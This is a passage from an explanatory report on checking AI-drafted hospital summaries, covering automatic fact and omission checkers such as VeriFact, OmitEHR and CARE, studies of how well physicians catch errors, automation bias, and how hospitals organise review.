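VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor corrects a misdiagnosis in a later note, the earlier note can still support the wrong claim. It also labels true statements "not addressed" when a new patient has few records or when a doctor adds something learned at the bedside. On hospital courses written by doctors, agreement was only about 79%, even after the team merged the two negative labels. The check therefore works best on the model's draft before a physician edits it.

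### What a source link proves

A source link connects a statement in the draft to the passage of the record it is based on. In MedAgentBrief, the Stanford workflow that drafts a hospital course one note at a time, the model itself selects the note for each link.

Such a link proves that the note exists and that the model cited it. The note may still not contain the statement, or a later note may have made the statement out of date. Software can check for the first problem by having an LLM judge compare the statement with the linked note. The second is harder to check for because the judge would also need the later notes.

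One of the drafts that Grolleau and colleagues checked described a patient as starting apixaban, a blood thinner, when the patient had switched to it from another one, fondaparinux. A link to the apixaban prescription would appear to confirm this description. But the next doctor also needs to know about the earlier drug, and whether the team changed it because it had failed or because a tablet was more convenient than an injection.

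VeriFact searches for evidence after the draft is finished, so it doesn't depend on the model having cited the right note. The facts it retrieves could also be used to link to specific passages rather than whole notes. Such links save the doctor from searching a long note, but they make it easier to miss a change of plan two lines further down. They also can't direct the doctor to anything the draft leaves out.

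### Key facts and quality scores

Grolleau and colleagues tested MedAgentBrief with a method called MedFactEval. Physicians picked the three essential facts for each patient, and ten language models voted on whether a draft included each fact and, separately, whether it contradicted that fact. These yes-or-no questions are more specific than asking whether a summary is good.

To find out whether the votes could be trusted, seven physicians judged the same three facts in each of 60 drafts, and their majority became the reference answer. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

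*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For drafts by GPT-4o, the ten models together reached a kappa of 0.81. Individual physicians, each compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 0.67. This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because both the models and the individual physicians were compared with a majority.

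For drafts by another model, DeepSeek-R1, the ten models scored 0.75, which was 0.02 above the physicians (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.11 to 0.15). The team had decided beforehand that the models could score at most 0.10 below the physicians. The interval extends slightly past that limit, so this result is much less convincing than the first. A cheaper panel of three models also met the standard on the GPT-4o drafts.

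In the pilot that Grolleau and colleagues planned, a physician would name a few critical facts, and the models would immediately check whether the draft contained them. That could work well for a discharge summary when the doctor has treated the patient all week. But a doctor who opens a chart summary because the patient is new to them can't name the facts in advance. The method also doesn't detect missing facts that nobody named. In the study, the physicians took their facts from finished discharge summaries, which don't yet exist when a hospital needs a draft.

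An LLM judge can also fill in a scoring form designed for clinicians. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, has nine items, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and succinctness. Such scores are useful for comparing two versions of a tool over hundreds of drafts, but less useful to a physician reviewing one draft, because a low accuracy score does not show which sentence is wrong.

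### Finding what the draft left out

To find omissions without a physician's list, software needs its own estimate of salience, or how much each sentence matters to the summary. One option is to ask a language model about every sentence in the record, which is slow and expensive. OmitEHR, a detector developed at Stanford, instead learns salience from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. Lin and colleagues built it in two stages, starting with the training:

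1. They collected 5,000 internal medicine admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and the hospital course that a clinician had written for each stay.
2. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence with that hospital course. It labelled 63.5% of sentences as unrelated to it (0), 30.5% as indirectly related (1) and 5.9% as directly included (2).
3. They trained a much smaller language model to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2. Besides the wording, this salience model uses features such as the type of note, the sentence's position and how often it recurs.

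The second stage runs whenever there is a new draft:

1. The salience model scores every sentence in the patient's notes.
2. The software removes exact duplicates and keeps the 100 sentences with the highest scores.
3. An LLM judge compares each of these with the draft, using the same labels from 0 to 2.
4. The software lists the sentences labelled 0 as possible omissions, with the most salient first.

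Lin and colleagues write the result as a formula:

*O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s in S : f_cov(s, B) = 0}*

*S* is the set of sentences in the notes and *B* is the draft. The salience score *f_sal* is the estimated probability that a clinician would have included a sentence's content, and *f_cov* is the coverage label. *TopK* selects the *K* sentences with the highest salience, and *K* is normally 100. The symbol ∩ means a sentence must meet both conditions. The possible omissions are therefore the most salient sentences that the draft doesn't cover at all.

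In this invented example, the record has five sentences and *K* is 3. The draft reads, "Treated for pneumonia and weaned off oxygen. Started apixaban for a clot in the left leg."

| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban started for clot in left leg | 0.92 | 2 | Covered |
| Kidney function fell sharply after the contrast scan | 0.81 | 0 | Possible omission |
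| Oxygen reduced from 4 litres to none by day three | 0.66 | 1 | Counts as covered |
| Scan shows small lung nodule, repeat in three months | 0.40 | Not checked | Missed |
| Patient slept well | 0.05 | Not checked | Ignored |

The tool finds the kidney problem but misses the lung nodule, which ranks fourth. Raising *K* to 4 would catch the nodule but require one more check. The third row shows that the tool also doesn't flag a value or date missing from the draft if the sentence containing it is labelled 1. This omission is harmless for the oxygen, but it could matter for a dose.

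The cutoff also excludes a lot in practice. In the 750 admissions set aside for testing, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled 1 or 2. An average admission had about 220 such sentences, many of them minor, so the top 100 could not include them all. A version of the model trained only on label 2, which marks content the doctor had stated directly, put 78.5% of the sentences with that label in the top 100.

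### How well OmitEHR works

Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft hospital courses for 25 admissions. They compared OmitEHR with an all-LLM pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini scored every sentence for importance. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked candidates without knowing which method had produced which list.

| Result | OmitEHR | All-LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
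| Omissions per draft confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per draft confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Drafts with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's lead is clear by either standard, but the size of the problem depends on which standard a hospital uses. The clinicians disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, so what counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion. OmitEHR's figure is higher than the 1.75 omissions per AI draft that physicians found in the San Francisco study of discharge narratives, but this doesn't mean that newer models leave out more. People are probably readier to call something an omission when they see the specific missing sentence than when they have to notice the gap themselves. Each candidate also came with a language model's short explanation, which may have swayed the reviewers,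 and the lists contained no deliberately wrong candidates to test for that.

The review measured how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions the tool missed. To count the missed omissions, clinicians would have had to read the full notes, which average about 580 sentences per admission. An empty list from OmitEHR is therefore not evidence that a draft is complete.

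Checking one draft took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage judge, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The corresponding all-LLM pipelines cost about six times as much and took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. Labelling the 5,000 past admissions was a one-time cost of $678. The judge checks at most 100 sentences, so a longer record adds little to the cost.

The salience model's advantage is less certain than the review suggests. It ranked sentences better than GPT-5-mini when tested against GPT-5-mini's labels of what doctors had included. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini's labels matched each clinician's on about 70% of these sentences, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 81%.

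A model trained on past summaries also learns the habits of the doctors who wrote them, including the important things they leave out. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention the physiotherapist's findings, the model will rank such findings low and won't flag their absence. Over thousands of admissions, one doctor's oversight has little effect, but if most doctors share an oversight, the model will treat summaries with that omission as complete.

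### Setting a limit on missed errors

The checkers described so far produce scores or lists, and someone has to decide which scores deserve a doctor's attention. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, choose the cutoffs with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold on labelled examples so that the expected error stays below a chosen limit. For false statements it works like this:

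1. GPT-5 labels each sentence in a set of past drafts as supported or unsupported. This is the calibration set.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates every sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average is the sentence's support score.
3. The software tries out thresholds. At each one, it flags every sentence with that score or a lower one and counts the drafts in which an unsupported sentence still escapes.
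4. It keeps the lowest threshold that meets the limit. For new drafts, only the cheaper model has to run.

The rule for the third and fourth steps is:

*(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α*

Here *n* is the number of calibration drafts, *m* is the number in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes, and α is the accepted error rate. Bedi and colleagues mostly used 0.15. With 99 calibration drafts, errors could therefore escape in at most 14. The added 1 counts the next patient's draft as a failure, in case the calibration drafts happened to be easy. If that draft comes from the same pool as the other 99, it is no more likely to fail than they are, so the expected failure rate stays within 15%.

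Omissions need two thresholds, because a sentence from the record should reach the doctor only if it is both important and missing from the draft. The average share of omissions not shown to the doctor must stay within 15%. Before looking at the results, the team lists pairs of thresholds from loosest to strictest. The software tests the pairs in that order, stops at the first failure, and chooses the passing pair that gives the doctor the least to read. This procedure meets the 15% limit with 95% confidence.

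The two thresholds must be tested together this way. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and added the other without testing the pair, 19% to 50% of omissions stayed hidden.

The method also needs at least 19 calibration documents. A checker that fails on 15% of documents would have no failures on 18 documents 5.4% of the time, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. With 19 documents, the figure is 4.6%.

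### How much a doctor would have to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of summary. On average, it stayed within the 15% limit for all of them, but the amount of text it sent to the doctor varied enormously. These are three of the five:

| Type of summary | Drafts with an unflagged unsupported sentence | Draft sentences flagged | Source sentences shown as possible omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
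| Radiology impressions | 5.7% | 24% | 26% |
| Hospital courses | 12.5% | 14% | 62% |
| Discharge summaries from many notes | 12.8% | 23% | 66% |

Flagging an eighth to a quarter of a short draft is manageable, but the method is hardly usable yet for omissions from a long record. In the last row, the doctor would have to read 236 of 359 sentences, so the summary saves very little work. At least one omission stayed hidden in 94% of those cases, because the limit applies to the average share of omissions, not to whether any remain. About a fifth of the sentences shown were repeats that the software could have merged. The whole process cost $0.87 per patient.

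OmitEHR fixes the number of sentences to check but can't limit how much it misses, while CARE limits the expected share of misses but may produce a long list. For a doctor with five minutes, OmitEHR's short list is probably more useful, as long as nobody assumes it is complete.

In a small trial, three clinicians reviewed 75 drafts, about half of them with an earlier version of CARE's flags. Without flags, they marked 50% of the omissions. With flags, 79% were marked by the clinician or flagged by the software, but this figure includes flagged omissions that the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be chance. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags, and clinicians were no more likely to edit a false sentence when it was flagged. The three clinicians also co-wrote the study, so they had more reason than most to take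 the flags seriously.

### When the limit no longer holds

CARE's guarantee depends on new drafts coming from the same pool as the calibration drafts. Distribution shift breaks that condition. For example, suppose that each unsupported sentence has a 10% chance of escaping the flags. If short stays produce one such sentence per draft, errors escape in 10% of drafts, within the limit. If long stays produce four, and each escapes independently, the figure is:

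*1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34*

The threshold is the same, but the failure rate is now more than twice the limit.

Bedi and colleagues tested this by calibrating on short documents and checking long ones. For discharge summaries drawn from many notes, the check missed unsupported sentences in 17.5% of drafts, somewhat above the limit. The omission thresholds held up better. When the team moved them from one kind of summary to another, the hidden share stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 combinations. The thresholds had started well below the limit, which left room for performance to worsen. This is reassuring for the five datasets tested, but there is no mathematical guarantee of the same result on others.

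The check also needs recalibrating when the summarising model changes. CARE flagged about 14% of sentences when Llama 3.3 wrote the drafts, but it had to flag between 37% and 62% to stay within the same limit when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote them. If a hospital changed models and recalibrated, its doctors could have three or four times as many flags to check.

Even without any shift, the limit applies only to the average over all patients. Suppose one patient in ten has had a transplant. Errors could go undetected in 60% of transplant patients' drafts and 10% of everyone else's, and the overall rate would be 15%.

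### Checkers that share the model's weaknesses

A model that misreads an obstetric code while writing a draft may well misread it again while checking the draft. In the VeriFact study, one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. CARE uses different models for drafting and checking, but the two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, come from the same family. In one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, clinicians found 19 false sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as supported. GPT-5-mini gave seven of them a perfect support score.

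This weakens the guarantee, because CARE limits only the errors that GPT-5 recognises. Bedi and colleagues simulated a bad case where the labels missed mainly the errors that GPT-5-mini would also approve. For discharge summaries from many notes, the share of drafts with an escaped error rose from 13% to 27%. CARE did better when tested against clinicians' labels. Across 46 documents, it flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as false, counting each clinician's marks separately. However, most of those documents had also been used for calibration, and none came from the discharge dataset with the worst simulated results.

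Using models from several companies, as MedFactEval does, should help, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models make. The models probably share many mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text.

The evidence for the checkers is about as narrow as the evidence for the summarisers. The VeriFact test used intensive-care patients from a public database, the OmitEHR test used internal medicine patients at one academic centre, and the MedFactEval test used 30 patients at Stanford. The CARE test covered more kinds of document, five in all, but clinicians checked the labels for only three. All four methods come from Stanford, and Nigam Shah, a professor there, is an author of all four papers. None of the papers reports a test by an independent group.

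A hospital can recalibrate CARE on its own records. With 50 to 100 documents, the reading load was close to what it was with the full calibration set. Calibrating on 100 long discharge records costs about $114, which covers drafting the summaries, labelling with GPT-5 and scoring with GPT-5-mini. Labels from the hospital's own clinicians would avoid the weaknesses the models share, but the clinicians would have to read each record in full.

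## What physicians catch and miss when they check a draft

Clinicians have to catch the errors that automatic checks miss. Little is known about how often they do, because researchers who count the errors in drafts have rarely counted them again after a physician's review. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging AI advice about a diagnosis, and only some of it applies to summaries.

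### Looking up a statement and noticing a gap

A clinician verifies a draft by comparing it with the record before using or signing it. Like the software, the clinician can check a false statement against the record but has nothing to look up when something is missing. If the draft describes a narrowed heart valve as severe, the clinician can check the latest ultrasound report in about a minute. They will notice that the draft leaves out a transplant work-up only if they already know about it or come across it while rereading the notes.

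Rereading a patient's notes takes much longer than checking a draft's statements against them. If a draft makes 20 statements and each takes 30 seconds to check, the check takes ten minutes. The admissions used to test OmitEHR averaged about 580 sentences of notes. At 15 words a sentence and 240 words a minute, reading the notes for one average admission would take 36 minutes. A busy doctor is more likely to read the draft carefully and open the notes only where something looks odd. That should catch contradictions and implausible doses, but it misses any omission that leaves the draft coherent.

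A quick search also misses some false statements, such as GPT-4's wrong reason for a real increase in a patient's diabetes medication. Shemtob and colleagues report that the rater found the true reason by reviewing the full record. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of eye clinics, raises a similar concern about follow-up. A six-month review looks reasonable for someone with glaucoma, but a patient who doesn't reliably follow the treatment may need one after three months.

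A doctor's ability to spot omissions depends a good deal on how well they know the patient. A doctor who has looked after a patient all week remembers the fall on day three and may notice that the draft doesn't mention it. A doctor who is new to the patient has the most to gain from a summary but is the least able to spot what it lacks. Even the treating doctor may overlook a missing fact, because it seems so obvious that they fill it in as they read, and the next doctor won't know to do the same.

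### What remained after editing at NYU Langone

The most direct evidence comes from a pilot at NYU Langone Health, reported in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days. Each stay had one hospital course narrative written by the patient's own clinicians and another generated by Epic's tool, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited the narratives without knowing which were which. They had up to ten minutes to read each patient's record, then three minutes to improve each narrative. Under a written standard, the text had to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, which here meant hallucinations and other erroneous entries.

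The researchers measured editing by counting the fewest character changes that would turn the original into the edited version:

*share edited = character changes ÷ length of the longer version*

On average, residents edited 31.5% of an AI draft and 44.8% of a physician's narrative. The edits also changed the meaning of the AI drafts less. Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were closer to the standard before editing.

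The drafts may well have been better, but the figures would look the same if residents had missed more errors. The share of text edited is a poor measure of whether someone fixed the errors that matter. Correcting "no clot" to "clot" removes three characters, including the space, from a draft of about 2,000, or less than 0.2% of the text. Rewriting a clumsy paragraph about the patient's arrival could change a hundred times as much text without making the summary more accurate.

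Eight hospitalists (physicians who work only with inpatients) then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing the source. They too had ten minutes with each record. Two of them judged every pair, which gave 200 comparisons:

| Which edited version was freer of confabulations | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 |
| Physician's version, slightly | 43 |
| Physician's version, significantly | 9 |
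| AI version | 19 |

Confabulations remained after the residents finished editing, and the hospitalists noticed them more often in text that had started as an AI draft. Most of the differences were slight, and in group discussions the hospitalists attributed many of them to awkward language and events in the wrong order. They rated the edited AI versions as more complete but found no overall difference in quality.

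These results don't show what share of errors the residents caught, because nobody counted errors before the editing. Suppose an AI draft starts with four confabulations and a physician's narrative with two, and the residents remove half of each. The AI draft still has two and the physician's narrative has one, although the residents were equally alert to both. Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. Their data fit that idea, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the AI drafts had more errors to begin with. The 129 ties don't prove accuracy either, because both versions could have contained errors that the hospitalists missed.

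Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient may have been too little for the residents to detect subtle errors. Doctors who had treated the patients would probably have done better. But the residents had training in the standard and knew that accuracy was part of the task, so they had more encouragement to check for errors than a doctor has at the end of an ordinary shift.

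The tool is also out of date. Its models could process so little text at once that the software gave them summaries of summaries, and Small and colleagues blame this method for frequent errors in chronology. Newer models don't need this method, so they should make fewer of these errors. But the remaining errors would be no easier to spot for a resident with ten minutes to check the record of a patient they don't know.

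The small CARE trial gives a rough catch rate for omissions. Clinicians working without flags marked half of them, but these clinicians were co-authors who knew exactly what they were looking for.

### What users say about their own checking

In Stoiacovici and colleagues' survey at the Timișoara hospital, the 56 regular users of generative AI reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Thirty-six of them had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had gone into the record.

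Both figures are self-reported, and people may well overestimate their own diligence. The 70% is a share of documents, not of errors caught. Someone who reads every line of a draft without opening the notes can honestly say they checked it, but will still miss most omissions. The other 30% of outputs didn't necessarily go into the record unread, since some users may have concentrated on doses and dates and skimmed the rest, which could be a sensible use of limited time.

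Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (correlation −0.31). Those who had encountered a relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't. Finding an error may make people check more, but people who check more also find more errors, and a survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations. Similarly, trust may lead people to check less, but people who rarely check also rarely find a reason to trust the tool less.

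These users rated their trust in the accuracy of AI text at an average of only 44 out of 100, and 73% were worried about factual errors, about the same as among colleagues who didn't use the tools regularly. They apparently thought the time saved, which they estimated at an average of 26 minutes a day, was worth the risk. If that estimate doesn't already allow for proper checking, three ten-minute checks would cancel out the saving.

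The survey is small, and its 56 respondents included nurses and public health specialists as well as doctors. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, often for letters and translations, so the results may not apply to a summariser built into the record system. A tool that retrieves the notes itself could be harder to check, because the user may not have seen those notes.

### Recovering the reasons behind a treatment

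A reviewer may also have to add missing information that a search for errors would not reveal. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions in health communities on Reddit. In one, a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation described an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medications the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could not tell whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

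The medication record already showed which drugs the patient had received, so the next clinician needed the summary only for the reason they were given, which it left out. A doctor at the first hospital could have added the reason in a sentence. By the time the patient reached rehabilitation, finding it meant searching another hospital's notes or telephoning someone who remembered. Atiku and colleagues call this work reconstructive verification.

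Other contributors found the work manageable. One who had used language models for discharge summaries said they made mistakes and stripped out detail, but correcting the drafts still took less time than writing from scratch. Another always read the summary the record system generated, checked the details of specialist consultations and added what was missing. This clinician estimated that the tool had at least halved the time needed.

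A physician who had given up on AI scribes said that writing a note was how they organised and checked their own thinking. The same applies to hospital courses. To write one, a doctor has to go back over the stay and decide what mattered, and may remember an abandoned scan or an unexplained fever. Editing a finished narrative doesn't require that review. This seems to explain why physicians miss omissions better than laziness or blind faith in computers does.

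The forum posts are thin evidence. They show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Only four discussions dealt directly with checking AI drafts, the complaint about missing reasons came mainly from one person, and the researchers could not confirm anyone's profession.

Time savings can also disappear. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing their own. If that is true of short messages, it could also be true of a poor summary of a long hospital stay.

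### Automation bias in other tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and so miss its errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, often come with a computer's interpretation, an older parallel to the AI draft. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. The clinicians had the whole tracing in front of them, which is far less to check than a patient's record.

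*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the most striking figures, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were fake and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so these numbers are not an estimate of what happens in a clinic.

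Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to use or ignore. Half received the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85% with the original advice and 73% with the flawed advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

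That average covers all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the flawed advice made no difference to the other three, the drop on the affected cases was about 28 points.

Critics can argue that the drop reflects bad information more than automation bias. Both groups had advice, and the comparison group's was correct on every case, so part of the 14 points may be help that the other group didn't get. The trial cannot rule out, for example, that physicians without any advice would have scored 75%, in which case the flawed advice lowered scores by only two points and the correct advice raised them by ten.

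Other evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they would have been alone. The distinction between being misled and failing to check matters less for a summary. A doctor given only a written case may have no way to find out that the advice is wrong, but one reviewing a draft can usually open the record with one click, so accepting a false statement is at least partly a failure to check.

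### Patient messages and the Kenyan clinics

Checking an AI-drafted message to a patient is closer to checking a summary, because the doctor edits a text and sends it in their own name. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such drafts in a simulation and planted significant errors in four. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

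One message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft reply treated it as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the error, though they could have caught it from the message alone, without searching a record. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance.

The 65% doesn't apply directly to summaries. These errors were mostly bad advice, which takes medical judgement to recognise, whereas many errors in a summary are mismatches with the record that a doctor can look up. The messages also weren't real. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a physician's review will remove nearly all errors.

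In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice on a patient. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful suggestions in 115. In 67 of these, the final note reflected the suggestion, fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no harm to the patients.

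Clinicians thus followed 58% of the harmful suggestions. They followed only 22% of the helpful ones, measured by the cases where advice could have reduced a risk in the original notes. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the suggestions with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice was more persuasive. Some of the 67 are probably the clinician's own mistakes, which the software failed to correct.

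If a draft summary contains an error that matches what the doctor already believes, the doctor is unlikely to catch it, and reading the draft is unlikely to change the doctor's mind.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in which, unlike in some other studies, physicians evidently didn't adopt the software's assessments wholesale. To check for copying, the researchers trained software to identify which notes came from physicians who had received the chatbot's help, and it did hardly better than guessing. However, the test looked for a general difference between the two sets of notes, so it would not detect a handful of copied errors.

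### When errors become rarer

How much a physician's review achieves depends on the share of errors it catches:

*errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught)*

It is tempting to treat the share caught as fixed, so that a model with half the errors also leaves half as many in the signed summary. But people check less carefully when they rarely find anything. In the message study, 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may itself have lowered the physicians' vigilance. These invented figures show what could happen:

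| | Older model | Newer model, equally careful review | Newer model, less careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 100 drafts | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Share caught | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Serious errors left | 8 | 4 | 8 |

In the last column, the model makes half as many errors, but patients are no better off because physicians catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%. That drop is steep, and a real one might well be smaller. Any drop would still cancel part of the improvement, and a hospital that measured only the quality of the drafts wouldn't notice.

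Even careful doctors can come to check drafts less thoroughly as serious errors become rarer. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and one draft in 20 contains a serious error, a doctor spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each draft with a serious error. If the rate falls to one in 200, that rises to more than 33 hours. A doctor who has found nothing in that time has good reason to think it would be better spent with patients, and for most patients that is true.

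Physicians also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a draft contains one unsupported claim and two omissions, and a reviewer catches 70% of unsupported claims and 20% of omissions. On average, 0.3 unsupported claims and 1.6 omissions remain. Using a model that never made unsupported claims would eliminate only the 0.3. The 20% is a hypothetical figure and a low one, but even with the 50% from the CARE trial, omissions would make up most of the remaining errors.

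The formula leaves out any errors that the reviewer adds while editing, and a hospital would want to apply it to serious errors separately.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

One promising remedy is for doctors to form their own judgement before they see the AI's version. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Experienced primary care physicians maintained their accuracy even when the tool was wrong. They did much better than the radiologists, perhaps because the task was different or because they started with less misplaced trust in the tool. But they deferred to the tool noticeably more when its answer appeared before they had formed their own judgement.

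Before opening the draft of a discharge summary, the treating doctor could spend a minute writing down the main diagnosis, medication changes and whatever still has to happen after discharge, then check the draft for each item. This helps the doctor find some omissions and needs no software, but it won't help with facts the doctor has forgotten.

Forming a view before reading the summary is much harder when the patient is new, since the doctor can't form one without reading something. Reading the latest specialist letter first might be a workable compromise. The skin experiment can't show whether either method works for summaries, because its participants had a picture to judge and no long record to search.

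### Source links and warnings

After the pilot, NYU Langone and Epic linked every fact in the draft to the clinical note behind it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to automated output when it was harder to verify, so links that make verification easier should make people less likely to defer. Several of the clinicians on Reddit said such links were what made their record system's summaries useful. A paediatric anaesthetist, who often had only minutes before urgent surgery to review the history of a medically complex child, used the summary as a starting point for reading the chart.

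Links can only help a doctor who opens them, and a page full of them may be reassuring in itself. According to the same paper, software's explanations of its decisions do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Links to the evidence are not explanations, so the finding may not apply to them, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time. The trial would compare clinicians with and without the whole tool, so it would not isolate the effect of the links.

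Warnings have some experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used the same design as in their earlier trial, this time with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, and again put deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

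The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small. The physicians received both kinds of warning together, so it is unclear which one helped. Half the cases contained a significant error, so a warning was often justified, but on a ward where serious errors are rare, many warnings would be false alarms. A favourable rating could even do harm if all three models had missed an error in the draft. In the CARE trial, clinicians were no more likely to correct a false sentence when the software had flagged it. Some form of warning probably helps, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to show which form suits a summary.

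### Training

All the physicians in the 2025 trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, yet the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know which types of error AI can make and that clinicians can find its output convincing even when it is wrong. General warnings may not achieve much, because most of the users in Timișoara already worried about factual errors and still left nearly a third of the outputs without a full check. Users who had seen a relevant error themselves checked more. If that experience caused the extra care, showing doctors real mistakes made by their own hospital's tool might work better than a lecture on hallucinations.

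Practice drafts with planted errors would show doctors what they tend to miss and give the hospital an estimate of the share of errors they catch, which neither the NYU study nor the survey could provide. The planted errors should include omissions, and some drafts should concern patients the doctor has never met. Even then, the estimate would probably be too high, because doctors look harder when they know they are being tested than they do at the end of a shift.

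## How hospitals organise review and monitoring

Hospitals differ in who has to check an AI summary, when they check it and what they compare it with. A physician editing a draft about their own patient is much better placed to notice a gap than an administrator filing a letter about a stranger. Five arrangements cover most of what hospitals and clinics do:

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | Against what |
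|---|---|---|---|
| Optional draft | The treating physician | Before using any of it in the discharge summary | Their knowledge of the patient, and the notes |
| Draft to edit and sign | The doctor responsible for the discharge, sometimes with a senior colleague | Before the document leaves the hospital | The notes |
| On-screen summary that nobody files | Whoever reads it | Before acting on it | The notes, if the reader opens them |
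| Delegated check | Staff who aren't physicians | Before the summary enters the record | The letter it condenses |
| Sample audit | Software or a review team | Days or months later | The record |

An audit comes too late to help the patient concerned, but it is the only one of the five methods that routinely produces an error rate, so some hospitals combine it with one of the others.

### An optional draft at Stanford

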